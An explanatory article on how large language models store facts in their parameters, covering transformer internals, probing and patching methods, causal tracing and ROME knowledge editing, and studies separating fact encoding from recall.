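# What Large Pre-trained Models Store in Their Parameters, How Fine-tuning Uses It, and What Theory Has Established

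## Pre-trained models, their parameters and what it means to store knowledge

A pre-trained model is a neural network that has had one long round of training on general data, called pre-training, before any training for a particular job. The best-known examples are large language models, which learn to predict text. Their pre-training needs no human labels, because the correct answers are already in the text. *Pre-Trained Models* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "Beijing is the capital of China". If the last word is hidden, the correct answer is "China". Most current language models predict the next piece of text from what comes before it. Some older ones, such as Google's BERT, fill in a gap using the words on both sides.

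Fine-tuning is any later training that starts from the pre-trained model, whether the model learns by imitating examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The base model is the model after pre-training and before fine-tuning. A downstream task is a task people then use the model for, such as answering questions.

Training repeatedly adjusts a set of numbers, called parameters or weights, to make the correct word more probable. No one writes facts into these numbers, yet a trained model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" without consulting a database, so the parameters must store the fact in some form. Researchers only partly understand what that form is and how fine-tuning uses it.

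### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all of these models are transformers, a design from 2017 that passes text through a stack of similar layers. A transformer's parameters stay fixed after training, but its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, differ for every prompt.

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary. "The capital of France is" usually makes five, one per word, while a rare word like "photoperiodism" may take several. For each token the model looks up an embedding, a vector of d numbers, in a table of parameters. From then on every position in the prompt has its own running vector, the residual stream. Each layer adds to this vector and never overwrites it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as two additions, leaving out some rescaling steps:

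h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

At any depth, then, the stream is the original embedding plus everything that the attention and MLP blocks have added so far.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. At "is", a head computes a query vector, and at that position and every earlier one it computes a key vector and a value vector. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key and rescales the results into positive weights that sum to one. These weights determine how much of each value the head adds to the stream at "is". A head that puts most of its weight on "France" copies information about France to the end of the sentence.

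The MLP, the feed-forward part of the layer, works on each position separately:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ turns the d numbers of the stream into a longer list, often four times as long. The entries of that list, after the simple nonlinear function σ is applied, are the neurons. The matrix W₂ turns them back into d numbers, which the layer adds to the stream. In one influential interpretation, W₁ is a set of keys and W₂ is the set of values that go with them, which makes this block an obvious place to look for facts. The block also holds most of the parameters. With the fourfold widening, the two MLP matrices have 8d² parameters per layer and the attention matrices have 4d². In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 96 layers and d = 12,288, the MLP and attention matrices together hold about 174 billion of the 175 billion parameters, and two thirds of those 174 billion are in the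 MLPs. Newer models often use variants such as mixtures of experts, which contain many MLPs per layer and run only a few for each token.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the stream at "is" into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The model converts these scores into probabilities, and "Paris" gets the highest probability.

Only attention can bring information about "France" to the position of "is", since the embedding table and the MLPs handle each position alone. But "Paris" appears nowhere in the prompt, so some matrix has to supply it. The architecture alone doesn't determine whether the fact is in an MLP applied at the position of "France", an MLP applied at the position of "is", the value matrix of an attention head, or a little of each.

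### Ablation, patching and superposition

Researchers test whether a model needs a part by interfering with its computation. The simplest method is ablation, which means removing the part, or setting its activations to zero, and seeing what gets worse. If the model stops answering "Paris" when one MLP is removed, it needed that MLP for this answer. If the answer survives, that is weaker evidence that the MLP played no role, because redundant pathways can make up for the loss of a part that normally helps. Ablation can also damage functions that have little to do with the part removed.

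Activation patching is more precise. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, explain it with the same prompt. Researchers run the model on "The capital of France is" and save its activations. They then run it on "The capital of Germany is", which yields "Berlin". Finally, they run the Germany prompt again, but overwrite the activations of one component with those saved from the France run. If the probability of "Paris" jumps, that component carries information that helps to cause the answer. Repeating this for each component maps the information's route through the activations. But an activation in a middle layer depends on the parameters of all the layers below, so a successful patch shows where the information passes, not which weights supplied it. The maps are also incomplete. Barez and colleagues estimate that the set of components researchers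 identify for a behaviour typically explains 60–80% of its variance.

A further obstacle is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. This is possible because a space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Features represented along nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other to some extent. If a network uses superposition, a single neuron takes part in representing many unrelated features, and a search for one neuron that stands for Paris is likely to fail. Small artificial networks demonstrably behave this way, but for large language models superposition is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are common in large language models, but such neurons can arise even when a network has enough dimensions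 for all its features.

### The model as a knowledge base

The idea that a language model might stand in for a database of facts goes back to *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019). The paper took facts written as triples, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence), and turned each into a fill-in-the-blank sentence, such as "Dante was born in ___." By its definition, a model knows a fact if it predicts the missing word. The paper tested models without fine-tuning them and accepted only one-token answers.

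The 340-million-parameter version of BERT ranked the right word first for 32.3% of about 34,000 Wikidata facts, which covered 41 relations. A conventional system that extracted the facts from Wikipedia sentences known to contain them, with generous help in matching names, scored 33.8%. BERT reached 74.5% on the two one-to-one relations, such as "capital of", but only 1.4% on dates of birth, which came from a separate collection.

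Always giving the most frequent answer for each relation would score 22.0% on the same Wikidata facts, compared with BERT's 32.3%. A good part of BERT's score may therefore reflect a sense of what kind of answer is common. The one-to-one relations are better evidence of stored knowledge, because the same strategy scores under 2% on them. Petroni and colleagues themselves warned that BERT might have learned which words occur together without understanding the sentences.

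Follow-up tests partly supported this. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) added "not" to the sentences or put a misleading word in front, as in "Talk? Birds can [MASK]". These changes sharply reduced BERT's accuracy, according to the review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021). Other work that Han and colleagues cite found that BERT-like models assigned Italian nationality to people with Italian-sounding names. This guess is often right but requires no stored fact about the person.

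Petroni and colleagues, however, called their scores a lower bound, because a different wording might bring out a fact that their template missed. Later researchers used an optimiser to find better prompts and raised the score on this test to 64%. It is hard to say how much of the rise came from facts already in the model, since tuning a prompt on thousands of facts can encode in the prompt itself which answers are common.

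Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, moved from blanks to real questions. They fine-tuned Google's T5 models to answer trivia with no documents to consult, and compared the setting to a closed-book exam. Scores on the TriviaQA test set rose with size:

| Parameters | TriviaQA test score (%) |
|---|---|
| 220 million | 29.1 |
| 770 million | 35.9 |
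| 3 billion | 43.4 |
| 11 billion | 50.1 |

The original T5's pre-training included some supervised question answering, which might have explained the result. But a version with about 11 billion parameters, pre-trained only on unlabelled text, did slightly better, at 52.5%. Accuracy on held-out questions also levelled off after a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. This fits the view that the model already stored most of the facts and that fine-tuning mainly taught it to give them as answers. The trend with size has held up well enough for *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) to estimate the undisclosed parameter counts of commercial models from the facts they get right.

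The closed-book exam could not show how the model stored facts. Roberts and colleagues acknowledged that their model spreads knowledge over its parameters "in an inexplicable way", that nothing in training guarantees it will learn a given fact, and that they had no way to update or delete a fact it had learned.

In 2021, Han and colleagues gave the name "modeledge" to the knowledge that pre-trained models store as real-valued vectors, which human readers cannot interpret. They contrasted it with the entries of a knowledge base, where anyone can read that head h has relation r to tail t. They listed how to capture, store and use modeledge as open problems. They also called for a theory of why pre-training helps with downstream tasks, a question they judged "largely open" under realistic assumptions.

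The word has not become widely used, and it blurs the important distinction between parameters and activations. Han and colleagues write of knowledge in a model's "huge parameters", but their example of something unreadable is a representation the model produces, which is an activation.

### What "the model knows" can mean

Saying that a model knows a fact can mean that the model outputs the fact, that its activations carry it, or that its parameters store it. Often all three are true, as in the Paris example, but one can be true when another is false.

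Given the prompt "The capital of Velmora is Tesk. The capital of Velmora is", a decent model answers "Tesk". The answer is correct and the activations contain the fact, but the parameters store nothing about Velmora, which is an invented country. The guess about Italian names is also correct, although neither the parameters nor the activations contain the fact. The parameters that produce "Paris" remain in place while the model processes a soup recipe, even though its activations may then contain nothing about France.

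A model's activations can carry an answer that the model hardly ever gives. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 2 9B "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. They scored candidate answers in several ways, including the probability that Gemma generates the answer and the probability that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. They also trained a probe, a linear classifier, to score answers from the model's activations as it processed a question together with a candidate answer. They trained the probe on other questions, so it could not have learned this fact in training.

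| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

In 1,000 attempts the model never produced "Volvo Buses", though it sometimes produced "Volvo". The probe ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones. Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge by pairing each right answer with each wrong one and taking the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. In this example the share is 3 out of 8 for generation, 5 out of 8 for "True" and 8 out of 8 for the probe. Over about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe scored on average 40% higher, in relative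 terms, than the best method based on outputs. The gap ranged from 14% for Meta's Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 7.2% of questions, the model generated no correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked every correct answer above every wrong one.

The Volvo example is weak evidence on its own, because both right answers contain a word from the question and a probe could learn to favour such overlap. But the gap also appears when the model is asked who wrote a book or which record label a musician is signed to, where the question rarely hints at the answer. A deeper objection is that a successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but it takes an intervention such as patching to show that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner point out that if you throw block letters into a pond, a good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, and no one would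 conclude that the pond represents the word. The probe was also given the right answer and only had to recognise it, which is easier than producing it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) makes a related distinction between encoding a fact and recalling it.

Claims about what parameters store are the hardest to test, because researchers can only observe it through activations or outputs. If a fact can be recovered from a model's activations or outputs, and it was in neither the prompt nor the probe's training data, it must have come from the parameters. This reasoning shows that the parameters store the fact, but not which weights hold it or in what form.

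We can ask three questions about any experiment, method or theorem in this area. What do the parameters store, and how much? How does the model use it, both to answer a prompt and to learn a new task by fine-tuning? What have researchers proved rather than measured, and how closely do the models in their proofs resemble real ones?

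## Locating one fact in a model's weights

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues made the best-known attempt to find where a language model stores a single fact. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. They traced facts to the MLPs in its middle layers, then rewrote one matrix there to insert false claims, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The edits worked, but researchers still dispute whether this shows where the original facts were stored.

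### Keys and values in the MLP

The edit builds on the key-value interpretation of the MLP, which comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out the bias terms, we can write the output of an MLP as a sum over its neurons:

MLP(h) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ · h)

Here kᵢ, the key, is the i-th row of W₁, and vᵢ, the value, is the i-th column of W₂. The dot product measures how well the residual stream h matches the key. The better the match, the more of the value the layer adds to the stream.

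To find out what the keys match, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each one, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most. Graduate students looked for patterns in these texts and found at least one for each sampled key. A key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

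The evidence on values was weaker. The test used the unembedding matrix to turn each value into a ranking of possible next tokens. In the upper layers, the top token matched the word that followed the key's strongest example for up to 3.5% of pairs. This is far above chance (0.0004%) but leaves most values unexplained. In the lower ten layers, the match rate was close to zero.

A layer combines many key-value pairs to make a prediction, so the pairs do not each hold one fact. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual value, so it came from combining values. Researchers still interpret the MLP as key-value pairs. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares this approach with sparse autoencoders,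 a popular method that trains a separate network to split activations into features.

### Three stages of recall

Recall involves attention as well as MLPs. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) explains the three-stage account that most researchers now start from. Take the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which should lead to "Apple". First, early attention layers gather information from the name's tokens into the last one, the only one of them that can attend to the whole name. Next, the model adds many attributes of Beats Music to that position, mainly through the early MLPs. Finally, information about the relation "is owned by" reaches the end of the prompt, where attention heads extract the attribute that fits the relation.

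Much of the evidence for enrichment and extraction comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which used the unembedding matrix to read the residual stream at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens for a subject also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs at this position reduced that share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

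To test extraction, they stopped the final position from attending to the subject in a band of middle and upper layers, which lowered the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. In 68.2% of prompts, the update from at least one attention layer had the answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLPs. The answer ranked only about 1,000th, on average, at the subject's position, so the heads did more than copy the most prominent attribute there.

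Some of the fact may also be in the attention weights. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in the larger GPT-J, the researchers found an attention head whose own matrices mapped the subject's tokens to the answer. They acknowledge that projecting weights and middle-layer representations onto the vocabulary is only an approximation. Still, the result complicates any claim that facts are in the MLPs alone.

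### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues located facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that runs the model three times on the same prompt. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which obscures the subject and usually makes the prediction wrong. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and measure how much the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

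They repeated this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could complete. The noise lowered the average probability of the right token from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. This strong effect at the subject, in the middle of the network, was a new finding, while the effect of activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers, was expected.

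The researchers next restored the outputs of MLPs and attention separately. Restoring one layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring the best band of MLPs recovered 6.6 points, and restoring attention recovered 1.6. The need to restore ten layers at once suggests that the model builds up the answer over several layers.

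To check that the answer depended on the MLPs, Meng and colleagues restored an activation while freezing the MLP outputs at the same token in their corrupted state. Restoring one of the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring a higher layer worked about as well as before. The MLPs in between must therefore compute something necessary for the answer. When the researchers froze attention instead, they saw no such difference between lower and higher layers.

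These are averages, and individual facts can differ. When the model named the maker of "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player". The pattern also depends on the architecture. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tracing on newer models and found that early MLPs were important in Meta's LLaMA, as in GPT. In Alibaba's Qwen and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers mattered more. However, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same MLP site as in GPT in models that fill in masked tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right.

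### The rank-one edit

To change a fact, Meng and colleagues treated the second MLP matrix of one layer, W₂ in the earlier formula and W from here on, as a linear associative memory. Such a matrix returns a stored value when multiplied by the matching key. A key here is the whole vector of neuron activations that enters W, not the row for a single neuron. Their method is called ROME, for Rank-One Model Editing, and its formula is

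W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

W′ is the edited matrix, k is the key for the subject, and v is the new value that W′ should return for k. C summarises the other keys that W handles, and L is a vector that sets the direction and size of the change. ᵀ turns a column into a row. The method gets its name because a column times a row gives a matrix of rank one.

The formula follows from least squares. Put the existing keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and their values as the columns of V. Suppose that W makes the total squared error ‖WK − V‖² as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

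WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The edited matrix should minimise the same error, but subject to the condition W′k = v. Adding this condition with a vector of Lagrange multipliers, L, gives

W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Lkᵀ

Subtract the first equation from the second and write C for KKᵀ. The old values V cancel:

(W′ − W)C = Lkᵀ

Multiplying on the right by C⁻¹, and using the fact that C is symmetric, gives the formula for W′. To find L, multiply that formula by k and set the result equal to v:

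L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The numerator is the gap between the new value and what the layer returned before.

As a small example of the edit, let C be the identity matrix, so that C⁻¹k = k. Let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 0), and let k = (1, 1). The old output is Wk = (3, 3), and we want v = (5, 1). The gap is (2, −2) and kᵀk = 2, so L = (1, −1). The matrix Lkᵀ has the rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Adding it to W gives W′, with the rows (2, 3) and (2, −1), so W′k = (5, 1), as wanted.

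The key (1, −1) is perpendicular to k, so the edit leaves its output at (−1, 3). The key (1, 0) overlaps with k, so its output moves from (1, 3) to (2, 2), half the change we made for k. An edit can therefore change the outputs for other subjects with similar keys. In a real model, C is not the identity, and C⁻¹ reduces this effect by shifting the change away from directions common among other keys.

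No one has a list of the keys in a trained layer, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from activations on Wikipedia text. To compute k, they placed the subject's name after each of 50 short random texts and averaged the activations at the name's last token. They optimised v so that the model gave the new answer when v replaced the MLP's output. A second term in the optimisation discouraged changes to how the model completed "Pierre Curie is a". The derivation assumes that W solves a least-squares problem, although the model was not trained to make it do so.

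The researchers ran the tests on CounterFact, a collection of false facts they built for the purpose. The table gives results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, made one at a time. The first two columns show how often the new answer became more probable than the old one. The last column shows how often the true answer stayed more probable than the new one for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

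| Method | Edited prompt (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Similar subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with limited weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning also changed the answer for many similar subjects, and the limited version often failed on paraphrases. ROME mostly avoided both problems. After the Curie edit, the model wrote that Curie collaborated with "a fellow physician" and had invented the first vaccine. It described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer both before and after the edit.

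However, the edit works in only one direction. Teaching the model that the Space Needle is in Paris does not teach it to name the Space Needle when asked about landmarks in Paris. MEMIT later extended the method to thousands of facts and spreads the changes over several layers. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) notes that repeated rounds of MEMIT edits gradually change unrelated behaviour. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that edits that pass the usual tests can fail when people ask natural questions or let the model answer freely.

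### Why a successful edit does not reveal the location

Meng and colleagues took their edits as confirming the tracing results. When they tried ROME at different tokens and layers, it worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, where tracing had also found the largest effects. But they compared averages over many facts. If tracing finds where each fact is stored, it should also predict which layer is best for editing that fact.

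Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, already predicted correctly. For many of the facts, tracing pointed to layers outside the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, but ROME still worked. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. The average score was 99% at layer 6, the usual choice, and above 96% at every other layer they tried except the last.

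At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its edit score was −0.13, although one would expect it to be positive. At most other layers it was close to zero. Across all the edits, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the edit score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME succeeds at almost every layer, which could leave tracing little to predict, so Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in editing success. That left plenty to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when they edited the model to give the right answer from a noisy subject, a task designed to resemble causal tracing. Even then, always choosing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using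 tracing to choose one.

This may be because every layer of a transformer adds to the same residual stream, so one layer can outweigh others. Suppose the weights in layers 16 to 20 raise the score of "Seattle" by 5. An edit in layer 6 that raises the score of "Paris" by 12 will change the answer, even though the weights behind "Seattle" are unchanged. ROME is good at finding such an edit because it searches for whatever value produces the new answer at the end of the network, without using the location of the old fact.

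Hase and colleagues hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues similarly conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact. If so, editing a fact into a layer shows that the layer can store it, but not that the original fact was stored there. Causal tracing may still correctly identify where activations carry the information, but that is a different question from which layer to edit.

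The same problem affects other claims about location. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) studied truthful answering in Alpaca-7B. A standard method identified 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads as the place where truthfulness was encoded, and simple edits worked better there than at random heads. With optimised edits, however, random sets of 16 heads often did just as well. Five of 24 randomly chosen heads, each edited alone, worked about as well as fine-tuning across the whole model. Truthfulness is a broad behaviour, not a fact, so the result does not carry over directly, but it shows that even a very effective edit at one small site can leave open where something is encoded.

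The best layer can also vary from fact to fact in newer models. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) applied ROME in English to 82 facts in Llama-3.1-8B and looked for the layer where the edit came closest to the change needed in Hindi. The best layer ranged from 4 to 24 across facts, and the most common one was best for only 27 of the 82.

### Several paths to the same fact

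Hochman and colleagues asked which layers must process the subject before a model can answer. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36, on 2,000 facts each. One example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should complete with "German".

The first step was to find the layer by which the model had processed the name enough to answer. This was done by "locking" the activations for "Angela Merkel" at some layer, which means copying them into all later layers at the same position. If the model still answered "German", the later layers' processing at that position was not essential. The earliest layer that passed this test was on average 4.6 in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen, well before the middle of either network.

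They then looked for layers to skip. They ran a second prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, and saved its activations. Back in the Merkel prompt, they fed the embedding of her name directly into a later layer and filled the skipped layers with activations from the Gates prompt. Jumping to layer 5 made the model answer "English", but jumping to layer 4 still gave "German". From layer 4, they made the longest jump that still gave "German", to layer 8, and continued this way until no further layers were needed to get that answer. They call the layers they could not skip a minimal path.

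The minimal paths averaged 5.9 steps in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the embedding as a step. For most facts, no single layer was enough. The paths skipped at least one layer for 33.1% of facts in LLaMA and 78.6% in Qwen. The skips were often short, averaging 0.7 layers in LLaMA and 2.0 in Qwen, so "non-contiguous" describes Qwen better than LLaMA.

When the search continued into later layers, it found a different path for 80.1% of the facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. These backup paths were longer and ended on average at layer 13.9 in LLaMA and 18.1 in Qwen. For about a third of the facts in each model, joining the start of one path to the end of the other still produced the right answer.

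This suggests an explanation for the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found. If recall takes several steps, an edit can succeed by changing any step the answer depends on, wherever the knowledge is stored. That fits the earlier results but is still a proposal, since these experiments patched activations and did not edit weights. A layer on a minimal path may store part of the fact or only put the subject into a form that another layer can use. Hochman and colleagues also do not know whether the models use the backup paths in normal operation. The paths might be leftovers from training that work only when someone forces the computation through them. The search was also greedy, so it probably missed other working paths.

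### Specialised neurons in stronger models

In apparent contrast, Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* that, among twenty open models, stronger ones devote their MLP parameters more narrowly to particular subjects. They chose 525 Wikipedia topics, such as people and events, and wrote ten multiple-choice questions on each with the help of GPT-4o. For each topic, they identified the neurons whose activity differed most between its questions and unrelated ones, removed those neurons' value vectors, and tested the model again.

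If the neurons are specialised, removing them should lower accuracy on questions about the topic more than on other questions. The specialisation score is the gap between the two accuracies after removal, divided by the original accuracy. Across the twenty models, the score correlated with accuracy on the questions at 0.92. In the Qwen1.5 family, it rose from 0.019 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.184 at 14 billion. Well-known topics also had more specialised neurons than obscure ones.

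Hong and colleagues also ran a fine-tuning test on ten topics, because a correlation across models does not show that specialisation improves recall. Training only the most active value vectors raised LLaMA2-7B's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.67, while training all the value vectors raised it to 0.63. Qwen2-7B showed a similar pattern. But the reported uncertainties, between 0.1 and 0.3, were larger than the gains, so the test is weak evidence that specialisation improves recall.

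The conflict with distributed storage is smaller than it looks. The score averages over removals of between 10% and 50% of the value vectors in each affected layer, and the method removes vectors from every layer after the first five, so "specialised" here does not mean confined to a few weights or a single layer. The method also deals with whole topics, whereas Hochman and colleagues traced single facts. A model could have neurons devoted to Angela Merkel in each of many layers and still need several of those layers to produce "German".

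The two studies also examine different parts of the network. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, the average minimal path is complete at about layer 5, roughly where Hong and colleagues begin their removals. Their method therefore doesn't touch many of the layers that seem to do the essential early work on a subject, but it may affect later processing, including the step that extracts the answer.

The strongest evidence for localized recall is about token position. The model assembles much of what it needs at the last token of the subject, in the early and middle layers. There is much less evidence that a single middle MLP stores the fact itself. Tracing showed a clear MLP effect only across a band of layers, edits worked outside the places where tracing found the strongest effects, and the newer models could recall most facts through more than one path. These results fit better with storage distributed across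 layers, with some specialisation among the neurons within them.

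## Facts that a model stores but cannot always recall

A language model can store a fact and still fail to recall it when prompted. For example, a model may fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis) either because training never stored the fact in its parameters or because the fact is stored but this question doesn't retrieve it. More data or a larger model could fix the first problem, while the second calls for better use of what the model already stores. An ordinary test can't distinguish the two, because the answer is wrong in both cases.

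In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tried to distinguish facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but fails to recall. They tested 13 models, using only the models' answers, and concluded that the strongest models had stored nearly all the facts in the test and that most of their errors were failures of recall.

### One fact, five profiles

The WikiProfile benchmark has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten prompts for each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again.

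Two of the ten prompts test whether the model encodes the fact. One gives it the Wikipedia passage and stops just before Paterson's name. The other gives the same passage but ends with a question about the bassist. Four more prompts ask about the fact with almost no context. Two are differently worded questions about who the bassist is, and two reverse the question by naming him and asking for the band, as in "Which band was formed by Bobby Paterson with three guys from Friends Again?" The last four prompts are multiple-choice versions of these questions.

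The model answers each prompt eight times, and another model grades the answers. The score for a prompt is the share of correct answers after leaving out those that are partly right or unclear. A model counts as encoding a fact if it scores above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding prompts. It counts as knowing the fact if it scores above 0.5 on all four open questions.

Calderon and colleagues asked the four questions with and without thinking, meaning any intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. They tested encoding only without thinking. The results give each fact one of five profiles. In the table, "completes the passage" means that the model passes at least one encoding prompt, and the percentages are shares of all facts.

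| Profile | What the model does | GPT-5 (%) | Gemini 3 Pro (%) | Gemma 3 27B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Completes the passage and answers all four questions at once | 61.6 | 72.2 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | Completes the passage but needs to think to answer all four | 21.5 | 14.9 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | Completes the passage but fails at least one question even with thinking | 12.2 | 10.9 | 31.6 |
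| Inference without encoding | Cannot complete the passage but answers all four with thinking | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | Cannot complete the passage and fails at least one question even with thinking | 4.0 | 1.6 | 23.1 |

GPT-5 encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98%. Without thinking, GPT-5 did not recall 34% of all the facts even though it had encoded them, and Gemini 3 Pro did not recall 26% (second and third rows combined). Thinking recovered 64% of these unrecalled facts for GPT-5, 58% for Gemini 3 Pro, and between 40% and 65% across all the models trained to think before they answer.

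Larger models mainly encoded more facts. As Google's Gemma 3 grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% of the facts, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. Obscurity reduced recall more than encoding. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the obscure ones.

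### Storage or a good guess

The encoding prompts contain about 100 words of context on average, which may help a model guess the answer. To guard against this, Calderon and colleagues used a language model to select only answers that it rated hard to guess from the passage, and they tested encoding with thinking turned off so that the tested models could not infer the name by reasoning. They also raised the passing score from 0.5 to 0.99, and the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts. The higher score rules out occasional lucky guesses, but a model that always fills the gap with the most plausible name would still pass whenever that name is right.

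Given the same passages, the small model Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts, so most of the answers cannot be obvious from the context. Larger models, however, may be better at guessing from subtle clues.

Calderon and colleagues also found that thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that a model did not directly know, but only 5–20% of the non-encoded ones. This difference suggests that the encoding prompts measure more than the ability to guess from a passage, since they also predict what a model can answer without the passage. Still, a well-known fact may be both easier to guess from a passage and easier to recover by thinking. For GPT-5, the comparison also rests on only about 100 non-encoded facts.

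*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a stricter control for the effect of a cue. It gives the model only the first token of the correct answer, then compares the result with the results from wrong first tokens that fit the same type of answer and were equally probable beforehand. WikiProfile has no such comparison for its passages.

Part of the gap between encoding and knowing also comes from the definitions. A model that passed each prompt with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, would encode 99% of the facts, because it needs to pass only one of two prompts, but would know only 66%, because it needs to pass all four. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so the true effect is probably smaller. A fairer comparison uses only the direct questions, which ask for the same name as the encoding prompts. GPT-5 passed both of these for 82.9% of the facts it encoded,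 so it still failed to recall a substantial share, about 17%, in the same direction as the original text.

### Why thinking helps

In models trained to think, thinking improved answers to the WikiProfile questions, even though these questions need no chain of deductions. It made at least one of the eight answers more likely to be correct, and it increased the share of questions the models answered correctly nearly every time. More varied answers could explain the first improvement by chance, but not the second. Gemma 3 had no such training and was only prompted to write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. In its larger versions, this made at least one correct answer more likely but consistently correct answers less common.

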